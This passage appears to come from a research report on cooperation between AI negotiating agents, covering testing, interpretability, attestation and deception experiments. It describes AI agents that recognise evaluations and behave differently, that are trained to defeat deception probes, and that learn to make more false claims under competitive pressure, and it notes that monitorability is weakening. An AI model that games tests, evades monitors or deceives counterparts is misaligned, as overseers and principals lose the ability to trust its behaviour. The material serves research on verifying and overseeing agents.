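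If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose the first firm lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so the first agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. In the researchers' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are the same as in the engineering firms' game. The first firm's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. The firm gains when its own agent defects more often, but it loses more because the other agent also defects more often.

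The result depends on the payoffs. In the engineering firms' game, where a lone defector gets 5, the same change raises the first firm's average payoff to 3.08, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium with this measure. The highest threshold that both firms would keep is two-thirds. Each agent then cooperates two-thirds of the time, and each firm gets about 2.56.

Other measures of difference can do better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved a folk theorem for this setting: any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, and that measure need only take the values 0 and 1. They also proved that, under some natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both sides the same payoff. This would rule out lopsided equilibria like the one in which the second firm got 4.2 and the first 1.2. But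 the proof covers only symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The engineering firms' game doesn't have this property, although the version with a payoff of 4 does.

The researchers also trained neural networks to play such games. Networks that started from random settings and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

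The agents must be able to trust the similarity score they see. It could come from a mediator, or from evidence that both firms generated their agents with the same code. The name of the model would not be enough, because two firms can use the same commercial model and give it opposite instructions. Either firm could then switch its agent to defection without making the two agents look less similar.

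### Why a neural network is hard to read

Most current negotiating agents are language models, which are neural networks. If the first engineering firm published its agent's full code, the second would receive a fairly short program and a file of many billions of numbers, called weights. The program multiplies and adds these numbers to turn one piece of text into another. The weights determine how the agent responds to any input, but the second firm would not find a policy such as "keep the best engineers on the project" written in any of them.

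Lin and colleagues consider such policies incomprehensible to other agents. Size is also a problem. If two networks take each other as input, at least one must process a network with at least as many weights as its own, but successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks under full transparency.

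The other side could simulate a firm's agent without understanding its network, but it would need a copy of the agent, which it could also use to rehearse the whole negotiation. In practice, it would have to rely on testing the agent, examining parts of its internal workings, or checking which program is running.

### Black-box testing

In black-box testing, an examiner gives the agent inputs and observes its behaviour without seeing its weights. Suppose the second firm puts the first firm's agent through 1,000 trial projects, drawn at random from the kinds of project the firms expect, and the agent never breaks a promise. The second firm can then be 95 per cent confident that the agent breaks its promises in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such projects.

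This conclusion holds only if the agent treats real projects as it treated the trials. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can deviate undetectably on every input outside the test set. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a real project from a trial. If no trial project was worth more than $5 million, the agent could keep its promises on projects up to that value and break them on the $10 million contract.

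Many AI systems now suspect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently there than it does elsewhere, though this result does not show that the model's suspicion changed its behaviour.

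Evaluation awareness is a greater problem between rival principals than in ordinary safety testing. A developer that tests its own model usually wants an accurate result, but the first engineering firm would profit if its agent passed the second firm's tests and then defected. The firm therefore has a reason to train or instruct its agent to do this, and an agent that complied would still be representing the firm faithfully.

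Continuous monitoring avoids some of this difficulty because it covers real use. A monitor, often another language model, reviews an agent's actions and the text in which the agent reasons before acting. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Both assessments concern overseers, who may have privileged access to the model. A rival firm would know less, because it would normally see only the messages the agent sends.

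### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in the network's activity. An examiner might train a probe on cases where a model knowingly makes false statements, then check whether the same pattern appears when the model promises to send its best engineers. If it does, the promise may be insincere, even if its wording gives no sign of that.

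A probe still reveals much less than reading the whole program would. It detects only the pattern it has learned, and a model might represent a planned defection in some other way. It also examines the network only as it processes a particular input, so a probe may find nothing during a trial if the agent decides to defect only when it sees the real contract. The firm controls its agent's training, so it could also train the agent until a known probe no longer detected planned defections.

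Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability to help agents reason about one another, but they list the gap between their small programs and large neural networks as an open problem. DupocBot needs a proof of what the other program will do. A probe gives evidence about one part of a computation, which may justify more trust but cannot rule out an undetectable deviation.

### Attestation

Even a perfect reading of a program is useless if the firm runs a different one. Attestation is evidence of which program is running. The table compares three techniques that can provide parts of that evidence.

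| Technique | How it works | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Anyone with a file can compute a short fingerprint of it, and the slightest change to the file gives a different fingerprint | The file is the same one that the other side examined | The firm may be running another file |
| Trusted hardware | A processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip | A genuine chip loaded that software | Physical tampering, and any inputs that the signed record leaves out |
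| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The firm commits itself to a set of weights without revealing them, then proves mathematically that they produced a certain output from a certain input | The output came from those weights | The firm may have run the model many times and sent only the answer it preferred |

Hashing is routine and takes little computing. Makers of server processors and AI chips already sell hardware that can sign a record of the software it loads. This hardware is vulnerable because the firm under inspection usually has physical control of the chip, or rents it from a company that does, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on the chip, but producing one takes far more computing than running the model, so they suit a single important decision better than a long negotiation.

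All three techniques must cover a language model's instructions as well as its weights, because its behaviour depends on both. If the first firm attests only the weights, it can privately instruct the model to promise the best engineers and then keep them for other clients. If the firm also attests the instructions and lets the other side read them, it reveals the lowest share it would accept, unless it can prove one fact about the instructions without showing the rest.

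Attestation also makes testing more useful, because the second firm can at least confirm that the agent it tested is the agent it will face. Attestation could also make something like CliqueBot practical for neural networks. If both firms attest that they are running the same model with the same instructions, each can test its own copy as often as it likes to learn how the other's agent is likely to behave. But the firms would have to agree on a common agent first, and any instructions specific to one firm would make the copies differ.

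### Language models as readers of code

A firm can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by having its agent write an ordinary program that makes the decision. Lin and colleagues propose this approach, with language models as approximate interpreters of the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well such models can read strategic programs.

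The researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python code. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction. To make sure that the models were not relying on names and comments, they removed the comments and replaced the class names in one version, and replaced every name with a meaningless string in another. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the 12 models. The last three reasoned step by step because they were prompted to.

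| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Scrambling the code lowered the best models' scores only slightly, so these models must have followed much of the programs' logic. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model tested with and without it, and raised one model's score from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These models are all old now, and current ones would probably do better.

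An accuracy of 88 per cent could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever it predicts that the other will, and its predictions are wrong 12 per cent of the time, whether the other cooperates or defects. Against this program, a firm that submits a cooperative program gets 3 × 0.88 = 2.64 on average, while a firm that submits a defector gets 5 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.88 = 1.48. Cooperation is the better choice as long as the error rate is below two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent.

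But a firm that wanted to cheat would search for a program that the reader gets wrong rather than submit a typical one, and a single reliable example would be enough. The 239 strategies had not been written to mislead a language model, and changing the names in a program disguises it only mildly. The prediction task was also easier than the one in a negotiation, because it used an opponent that always cooperates and never reads the program or reacts to it.

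### Agents that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs of their own. All the agents used the language model Kimi K2 and played either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the coin game, where players can hurt each other by taking coins of the other player's colour. In each of ten stages, an agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous stage and wrote a new one. The two programs then received each other's code and played. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

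The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints often, meaning code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. They did not earn substantially more than their opponents in either game. Agents of every kind tended to do best against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds, so readable code neither fully protected the honest side nor left it helpless.

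Deception could still persist. The researchers used the payoffs to simulate populations in which more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting mix.

The programs also came to rely less on reading their opponents' code. The researchers traced this use while the programs ran and found that it peaked in the first stage, then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple versions of tit for tat, which react only to the other player's moves. The agents still paid attention to code between stages, since only about 10 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

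Repetition may explain much of the cooperation. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, so a program could punish a defection without reading the other's code. The engineering firms make their choice once, so they cannot punish a defection in a later round. The main experiment did not include a comparison with agents that could not see any code, which would show how much the transparency contributed.

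### Strategies written in prose

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player submits a strategy in ordinary English instead of a program. One player, the dictator, can share a sum of 60 equally or take all of it, and the other player has no say. A language model reads both strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against itself. A player's payoff from an amount v is ln(1 + v), so each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

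Glass entered nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reader:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but does not share with everyone | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
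| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's choice depends in a complex way on whom it faces | 52.86 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

The conditional cooperators ranked highest, and the two strategies that ignored the other player's text ranked last. This is partly due to the choice of entrants, because seven of the nine were conditional and all seven refused to share with Selfish. Selfish would have done better in a field with many unconditional sharers.

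When Mirror meets a copy of itself, it faces the same circularity as DupocBot, since each copy shares only if the other would. Löb's theorem resolves this for DupocBot, but in the prose game both sharing and taking are consistent with the text, so reasoning about the rule alone can't select one. The language model chose sharing. In a similar case that Glass reproduces in full, its explanation was that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat are cooperative in nature. The outcome therefore depended on the model's interpretation of what the author meant, and a different reader could choose taking.

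DupocBot defects if it cannot find a proof. A language model can recognise the same policy in different words and always reaches a verdict, but the verdict may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each repeated all 81 decisions and agreed with the original reader on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disputed cases concerned vague categories, such as whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocity. A strategy loses about five times as much when a dictator misreads it and refuses to share as when it misreads another strategy and shares, because sharing takes about 0.68 from the dictator and gives the recipient about 3.43.

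Accurate reading did not prevent all conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. When Cooperation coalition and Chivalry meet, each correctly understands the other's rule and takes everything, even though both would share with an ordinary reciprocator. Trained agents in the experiments by Stastny and colleagues punished each other because of the same kind of disagreement over norms.

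The game also prevents players from cheating on their own strategies. The text that other players read also determines the action, so an author who wants to defect has to say so in that text. Glass acknowledges that outside the game, a system under examination may be optimising how it appears to the examiner.

### The 2013 program tournament

In an earlier contest, held in 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program received its opponent's source code and had to read it for itself. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did. An opponent could exploit the sample entry by cooperating with the program that always cooperates and defecting against the sample entry.

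The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, with the winner biased towards defection. Glass takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse the code had failed badly. Luck also played a part. When a forum member repeated the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third on average, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

In the repeat, however, the two programs with the best averages were ones that had defected against almost everyone in the original contest. One of them waited nine seconds before defecting, so that a program trying to simulate it might run out of time and score nothing. The entrants had written for a contest in which others would try to confuse or exploit their code, and most had little time to prepare.

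Language models have clearly made reading easier since then. They can interpret hundreds of programs without special preparation, and they almost always agree on what a prose strategy means. But neither of the more recent tests included strategies designed to fool the reader, which some entrants submitted in 2013. Evidence that language models can read such strategies correctly would support code transparency more than a higher score on ordinary programs would.

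### The weakest premise

Cooperation through code requires that the other side can read the program, that the firm is running this program, and that the firm will not change it before it matters. For an agent that makes its decisions inside a neural network, the first condition is the hardest to meet. Attestation can give good evidence of which network is running, and the firms can repeat it before each important step, but it doesn't make the network readable. Testing and interpretability reduce the uncertainty, but the other side could still miss a change.

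The firms could instead let a short written program make the final decision. Readability is then much less of a problem, as long as the program does not hand the decision back to a network. A line such as "cooperate if the model judges the other firm trustworthy" is easy to read, but it reveals almost nothing about when the program will cooperate.

When a program is fully readable, the weakest premise is that nothing will change. The first firm could attest its program today and replace it tomorrow, or its managers could move the best engineers to another client after the program has chosen to cooperate. This risk is smallest where software controls the thing at stake, such as a payment that both firms have placed in an account that neither can withdraw from alone. It is much larger where the engineers' work is at stake, because they take orders from the firm.

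## Lying, private information and conditional disclosure

Suppose each engineering firm can read the program the other will actually run. An agent could still mislead the other firm about what it intends to do, what its principal wants, or what is true of the world. Reading its code helps less with the last two.

| Subject of the lie | Example | What the agent's code could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's intentions | It promises the best engineers but plans to keep them for other clients | The plan itself, if the other side can read it |
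| The principal's preferences | It gives the firm's minimum as $5 million when the firm would take $2 million | Only what the principal told the agent |
| Facts about the world | It says that twelve engineers are free when only five are | Only what the agent believes |

An agent can pass on its principal's lie in good faith. If the first firm falsely tells its agent that twelve engineers are free, the agent will sincerely repeat the number. Its code contains no plan to deceive, and a probe for knowing falsehoods would find nothing. To catch the lie, the other side would need evidence from outside the agent, such as audited staff records.

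### What competition rewards when nobody can check

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents bid for a client's project in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true skills, costs and delivery times. In one scenario, the client needed an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days and the other charged at least $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet both the deadline and the budget. GPT-4o played the client, which saw only the bidders' statements. GPT-4o also served as an auditor, comparing those statements with the profiles and counting the false claims.

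The researchers then let one bidder review a session, work out why it had won or lost, and rewrite its own instructions once. The table shows the results when the original instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | False claims per session before | False claims per session after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 3.46 | 3.92 |
| Grok 4 | 10% | 40% | 3.26 | 3.64 |
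| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 3.06 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 3.62 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 3.02 | 3.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 3.54 | 3.78 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents towards deception, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. The models had already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before they revised anything, and a single revision shows little about how agents evolve. The starting win rates are also puzzling, because the two bidders' averages add up to only about 8 per cent even though the client was told to pick one of them.

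The researchers also told some agents to win without lying, and Gemini won every time under this guidance. But the agents' underlying instructions still permitted deception, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session with the guidance, compared with fewer than four for agents without it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how honest bidders would do. Strategies that encouraged deception carried over better to new scenarios. Qwen won all of them with such a strategy and 67 per cent with the "honest" one.

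El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested selection more directly. They had two small models write pairs of sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and trained each model on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. Misleading or harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. In the sales task, false product descriptions remained rare under the standard training method, rising from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent for one model and from 2.3 to 2.4 per cent for the other. Neither experiment gave the audience a way to check claims, so we do not know how far checking would have reduced the lying.

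### Why faithful agents may refuse inspection

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for an object and a seller will accept $60. A sale creates a total gain of $40. If the seller's agent can read the buyer's agent but not the reverse, it sees the buyer's limit and asks for $99. The buyer gains $1 and the seller $39. If both agents disclose their limits after agreeing to an even split, the price is $80 and each side gains $20.

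If neither side discloses, we assume they settle on $80 three times out of four and otherwise fail to agree, so each gains $15 on average. The table gives the buyer's gain first.

| | Seller's agent discloses | Seller's agent hides |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent discloses | 20, 20 | 1, 39 |
| Buyer's agent hides | 39, 1 | 15, 15 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by hiding, whatever the other does, so two faithful agents both refuse an inspection that would have earned each principal another $5. A refusal is therefore not a sign that an agent was planning to cheat.

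Disclosure by both sides may not help unless they have also agreed how to divide the gain. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten recent models bargain over a price in at most six messages. In one condition the buyer and seller knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and in another they knew each other's exact price limits. With exact limits, two Grok 4.7 agents reached agreement every time, up from 80 per cent, but whoever made the first offer took most of the gain. Sellers took 99 per cent when they went first and 17 per cent when the buyer did. On a measure that rewards both agreement and an even split, seven of the ten models did better when they knew the exact limits.

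The results were worse in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Knowing everyone's limits led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so many profitable sales failed. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 95 per cent when they knew only how the traders ranked.

In a third game, where agents swapped goods, Erdogan and colleagues instead gave the exact values to a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the total gain. Both agents had to accept its proposal. The mediator came close to the maximum total gain with all four models tested, while agents that negotiated directly did better when they had less information. The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the mediator had a different goal as well as different information, but it suggests that exact information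 is most useful to a party that will not use it to demand a larger share.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

An agent could avoid the buyer's risk by revealing its secret only to an agent that has bound itself not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, worked out what this makes possible. Their game has four steps:

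1. Each player learns its own private information. All players know the probabilities from which it came.
2. Each player submits a commitment device, which is in effect a program that can respond to the other players' devices.
3. Each device decides which players may see its owner's information. It can withhold the information but cannot show a false version.
4. Each device chooses an action, using whatever the others have disclosed and, if needed, a random signal that all can see.

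In the paper's equilibrium, a player's device discloses private information only to players that have submitted the agreed devices. If everyone has done so, the devices carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits something else, the other players' devices withhold information from that player and act to limit its payoff.

In the sale, both agents could submit a device that discloses its principal's limit and trades at the midpoint if the other device is the agreed one, and otherwise discloses nothing and refuses to trade. A seller who substitutes a device that would ask for $99 never sees the buyer's limit and sells nothing.

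DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that these games can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player expects, given what it knows, to do at least as well as it could if the others punished it and withheld their private information. These outcomes include efficient ones that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out when traders can lie about their values.

Exact matching would make these devices as brittle as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that checks how the others behave. It extends ε-grounded FairBot and, like it, has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. If that chance is 1 per cent, a cheater can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

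The result assumes that the devices are readable and binding, that the players have agreed on an outcome, and that whatever is disclosed is true. The last assumption is easiest to meet for facts that leave evidence. A firm can prove its stock levels with records, but the most a buyer would pay may exist only in the buyer's mind. If the buyer falsely tells its agent that the limit is $70, both agents still follow the agreement sincerely, but the price is $65 instead of $80. If the seller also claims a minimum of $90, the two sides miss a sale worth $40. Conditional disclosure protects a secret from exploitation, but it can't make a principal tell its agent the truth.

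### When silence is bad news

An older argument suggests that commitments may be unnecessary, because parties that can prove their private information will reveal it anyway. Milgrom and Grossman each published a version of this result in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling.

Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $70, $80, $90 or $100, and the buyer can prove it. The seller sets a price halfway between $60 and its best estimate of the limit. If every buyer stays silent, the estimate is $85 and the price is $72.50. A buyer with a limit of $70 can't pay that, so it proves its limit and pays $65. Silence now implies a limit of at least $80, which raises the price for silent buyers to $75. A buyer with a limit of $80 therefore proves it and pays $70. The $90 buyer does the same, and only the $100 buyer remains silent, so the seller knows that buyer's limit too.

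Unraveling can fail if the other side is unsure whether a party can prove anything. A firm might stay silent because its agent is a neural network that nobody can read, rather than because it has bad news. Unraveling can also fail if disclosure is expensive, or if the proof reveals something else that the other side could exploit.

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the last case with two countries on the verge of war. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and it also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack if both are equally likely. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also find the weak point. A strong country therefore refuses inspection, and if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little to prevent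 war. Conditional disclosure solves this by letting the second country admit inspectors on the condition that the first has committed not to attack the weak point.

### Negotiating inside a sealed program

Letting the other side read an agent's code may expose the secrets stored in it before any condition on disclosure takes effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other in full. The copies report only the decisions the devices permit, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

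*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to inventions. The name combines AI with NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement. An investor won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen, but once he has seen it, he can use it without paying. An inventor who expects this will therefore keep the idea secret.

Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it. In the proposed arrangement, both sides' agents negotiate inside trusted hardware. The inventor's agent reveals everything, and the two agents divide the $6 million gain equally, so the price is $7 million. If they agree, the program releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything. The inventor ends up with $7 million instead of $4 million, and the investor with $3 million instead of nothing.

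Stephenson and colleagues proved that full disclosure is the only equilibrium here if the agents are faithful and the hardware is secure enough for the secret's value. To protect a more valuable secret, they propose dividing it among several hardware providers. Suppose three providers would have to collude to steal it, and each has an even chance of being caught and fined $10 million. All three would escape one time in eight. Under the paper's formula, theft is unprofitable unless the secret is worth more than $210 million, compared with $10 million for a single provider. These figures assume that breaches are detected independently, which may not hold if a widely used chip has a flaw. Some of the researchers work for investment and cryptocurrency companies, which may have a commercial interest in the technology.

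The agents must also recognise when it is safe to disclose private information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed.

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not sealed | 0.30 |
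| The environment is sealed | 0.45 |
| It is sealed, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is sealed, but the check fails | 0.09 |

Every model became more cautious after a failed check, but a successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more, while GPT-4o revealed about 70 per cent less than when it was given the claim without proof. On average, an assurance without proof had almost as much effect as one with proof, so a dishonest investor could exploit these agents just by claiming that the conversation was sealed. Bottazzi and Park did not use real trusted hardware, and several of the models were already old. They took up this question after a test in the game Diplomacy, where agents with access to sealed talks formed fewer and weaker alliances.

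### What firms and governments need to keep secret

A firm has more to keep secret than a single price. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs its company's prices, stock levels and strategy to negotiate well. Even a message that hints at low stock or a close deadline could help a supplier. The paper proposes a filter that checks each outgoing message, but the filter would not help if the supplier could read the agent itself.

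A zero-knowledge proof can establish one fact without revealing the information behind it, but sometimes that fact is itself the secret. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where confirming that a controlled chain reaction had worked would have shown rival programmes which approach to pursue. A buyer may also fail to ask about the property that matters. For example, someone who wants a forklift might accept proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds, even though the product is an elephant.

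Sealed negotiation avoids both problems, but the principals receive the final agreement without a transcript, so they cannot check how well their agents bargained. A government would also have to trust that its rival had not compromised the hardware, and it could lose far more than one contract if it was wrong.

### When only one player can be simulated

One-sided inspection hurt the buyer in the sale, but it can help a player whose main problem is that nobody trusts it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other player and learn exactly what that player will do.

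In one example, Alice could let a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines and neither side gains anything.

Now suppose Alice can simulate the assistant for $7,000. If it always cooperated, she would trust it without paying for a simulation, which would make defection profitable again. In the new equilibrium, the company defects 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. A cheaper simulation would reduce the company's defections but would not make Alice simulate more often. The old equilibrium, in which she walks away, still exists.

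Kovařík and colleagues proved that when distrust of one player is the only obstacle to cooperation, letting the other player simulate them creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided the simulation uses few enough resources. Simulation can be harmful when cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business, and one protects the profits with a four-letter password. The other wouldn't risk guessing it, because a wrong guess means prison. But if he could simulate his partner's choice of password, he would steal the money. His partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

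These results assume that a simulation also predicts the agent's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its version, Alice gains $20,000 if the assistant cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. The company can submit an assistant that randomly cooperates just over five times in six. Once Alice has paid for a simulation, trusting this assistant is still slightly better than walking away, but her expected gain doesn't cover the fee. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and the original distrust returns.

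Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can risk less money without the assistant knowing. Suppose partial trust earns her $10,000 if the assistant cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it doesn't. The assistant must now cooperate at least 88 per cent of the time to make full trust her best choice, and that leaves her enough profit to pay for a cheap simulation. Unpredictable randomness can also protect cooperation that depends on privacy. If the partner's agent picks the password at random, a simulation reveals how it chooses but not the password itself, so the business can go ahead.

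## Commitments, threats and the choice of an agent

If a firm can prove that it will keep a promise, it can use the same method to prove that it will carry out a threat. In the $100 dispute described earlier, a fight is worth $30 to each side. Suppose A demands $65 and threatens to fight if B refuses. B has good reason to ignore the threat, because A would do better to accept a counteroffer of $50 than to fight. But if B reads A's program and sees that it will fight over anything less than $65, B can get $35 by giving in or $30 by refusing. B therefore gives in, and A gets $15 more than an even split.

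### Promises and threats need the same proof

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain power over the other side by giving up some freedom of choice. The essay became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer if he just says this is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets his price.

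The bet is useless unless the seller can see it. It must also be hard to undo because, as Schelling pointed out, the seller might otherwise pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Suppose a company's directors authorise their agent to pay up to $16,000, and they cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has no reason to hold out for more, because the agent has no authority to pay it and the directors cannot raise the limit until they meet.

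The engineering firm that overstated its minimum to its own agent was bluffing only if it could change the instruction during the talks. If it could not, the agent would turn down $4 million, and code transparency would let the other firm confirm this.

Restricting agents to promises would be difficult, because many useful programs, including DupocBot, combine a promise to cooperate with a threat to defect. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk warned more specifically about subagents that powerful AIs might deploy, bound by instructions that others can audit. Such subagents could help the AIs cooperate, but they could also let each side lock in a demand that the other will not accept.

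### Appointing an agent that wants something else

A faithful agent in A's position would take the $50, because its principal would want that once B had refused. A's principal would therefore do better with an agent that preferred to fight, provided B knew of that preference. Economists use the term strategic delegation for cases where a principal gains by appointing an agent whose preferences differ from its own.

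*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) illustrates the idea with a monopolist facing a possible new competitor. If the competitor enters, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting a price war. The competitor expects the monopolist to share, so it enters. But if the monopolist has visibly delegated the decision to a manager who would fight anyway, the competitor stays out and the monopolist keeps all its profits.

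The tactic can also leave both principals worse off. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. The firms' agents choose quantities simultaneously. If the other firm sells q units, a faithful agent maximizes its firm's profit by selling (12 − q)/2. Each agent's choice is the best reply to the other's only when both sell 4 units. The price is then $4 and each owner earns $16.

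Now suppose the first owner gives its agent a goal of profit plus $2.40 for each unit sold. The agent's best reply becomes (14.4 − q)/2. The second agent sees this goal, expects the first to sell more, and cuts its sales to keep the price from falling too far. The first firm sells 5.6 units and the second 3.2, at a price of $3.20. The table lists the owners' profits, with the first owner's first.

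| | Second agent is faithful | Second agent is sales-driven |
|---|---|---|
| First agent is faithful | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| First agent is sales-driven | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better with a sales-driven agent whatever the other does, so both appoint one and each earns $11.52 instead of $16. Neither could then gain by changing the size of the bonus. The price falls from $4 to $2.40, so buyers gain $14.08, which is more than the owners' combined loss of $8.96.

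Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, proved a more general result for managers whose pay depends on both profit and revenue. Their formulas give the same profits of $16 and $11.52. The example uses a bonus on units sold, as Vickers did, because revenue equals profit in a market with no costs and a revenue bonus would have no effect.

The effect on owners depends on how the firms compete. If they sell slightly different products and choose prices instead of quantities, each firm's best reply to a rival's higher price is to raise its own. Fershtman and Judd showed that owners then choose agents that are less eager to sell than a faithful agent would be. Prices rise, both owners earn more, and buyers are worse off. When firms choose quantities, the incentive to appoint an unfaithful agent weakens as the number of firms grows.

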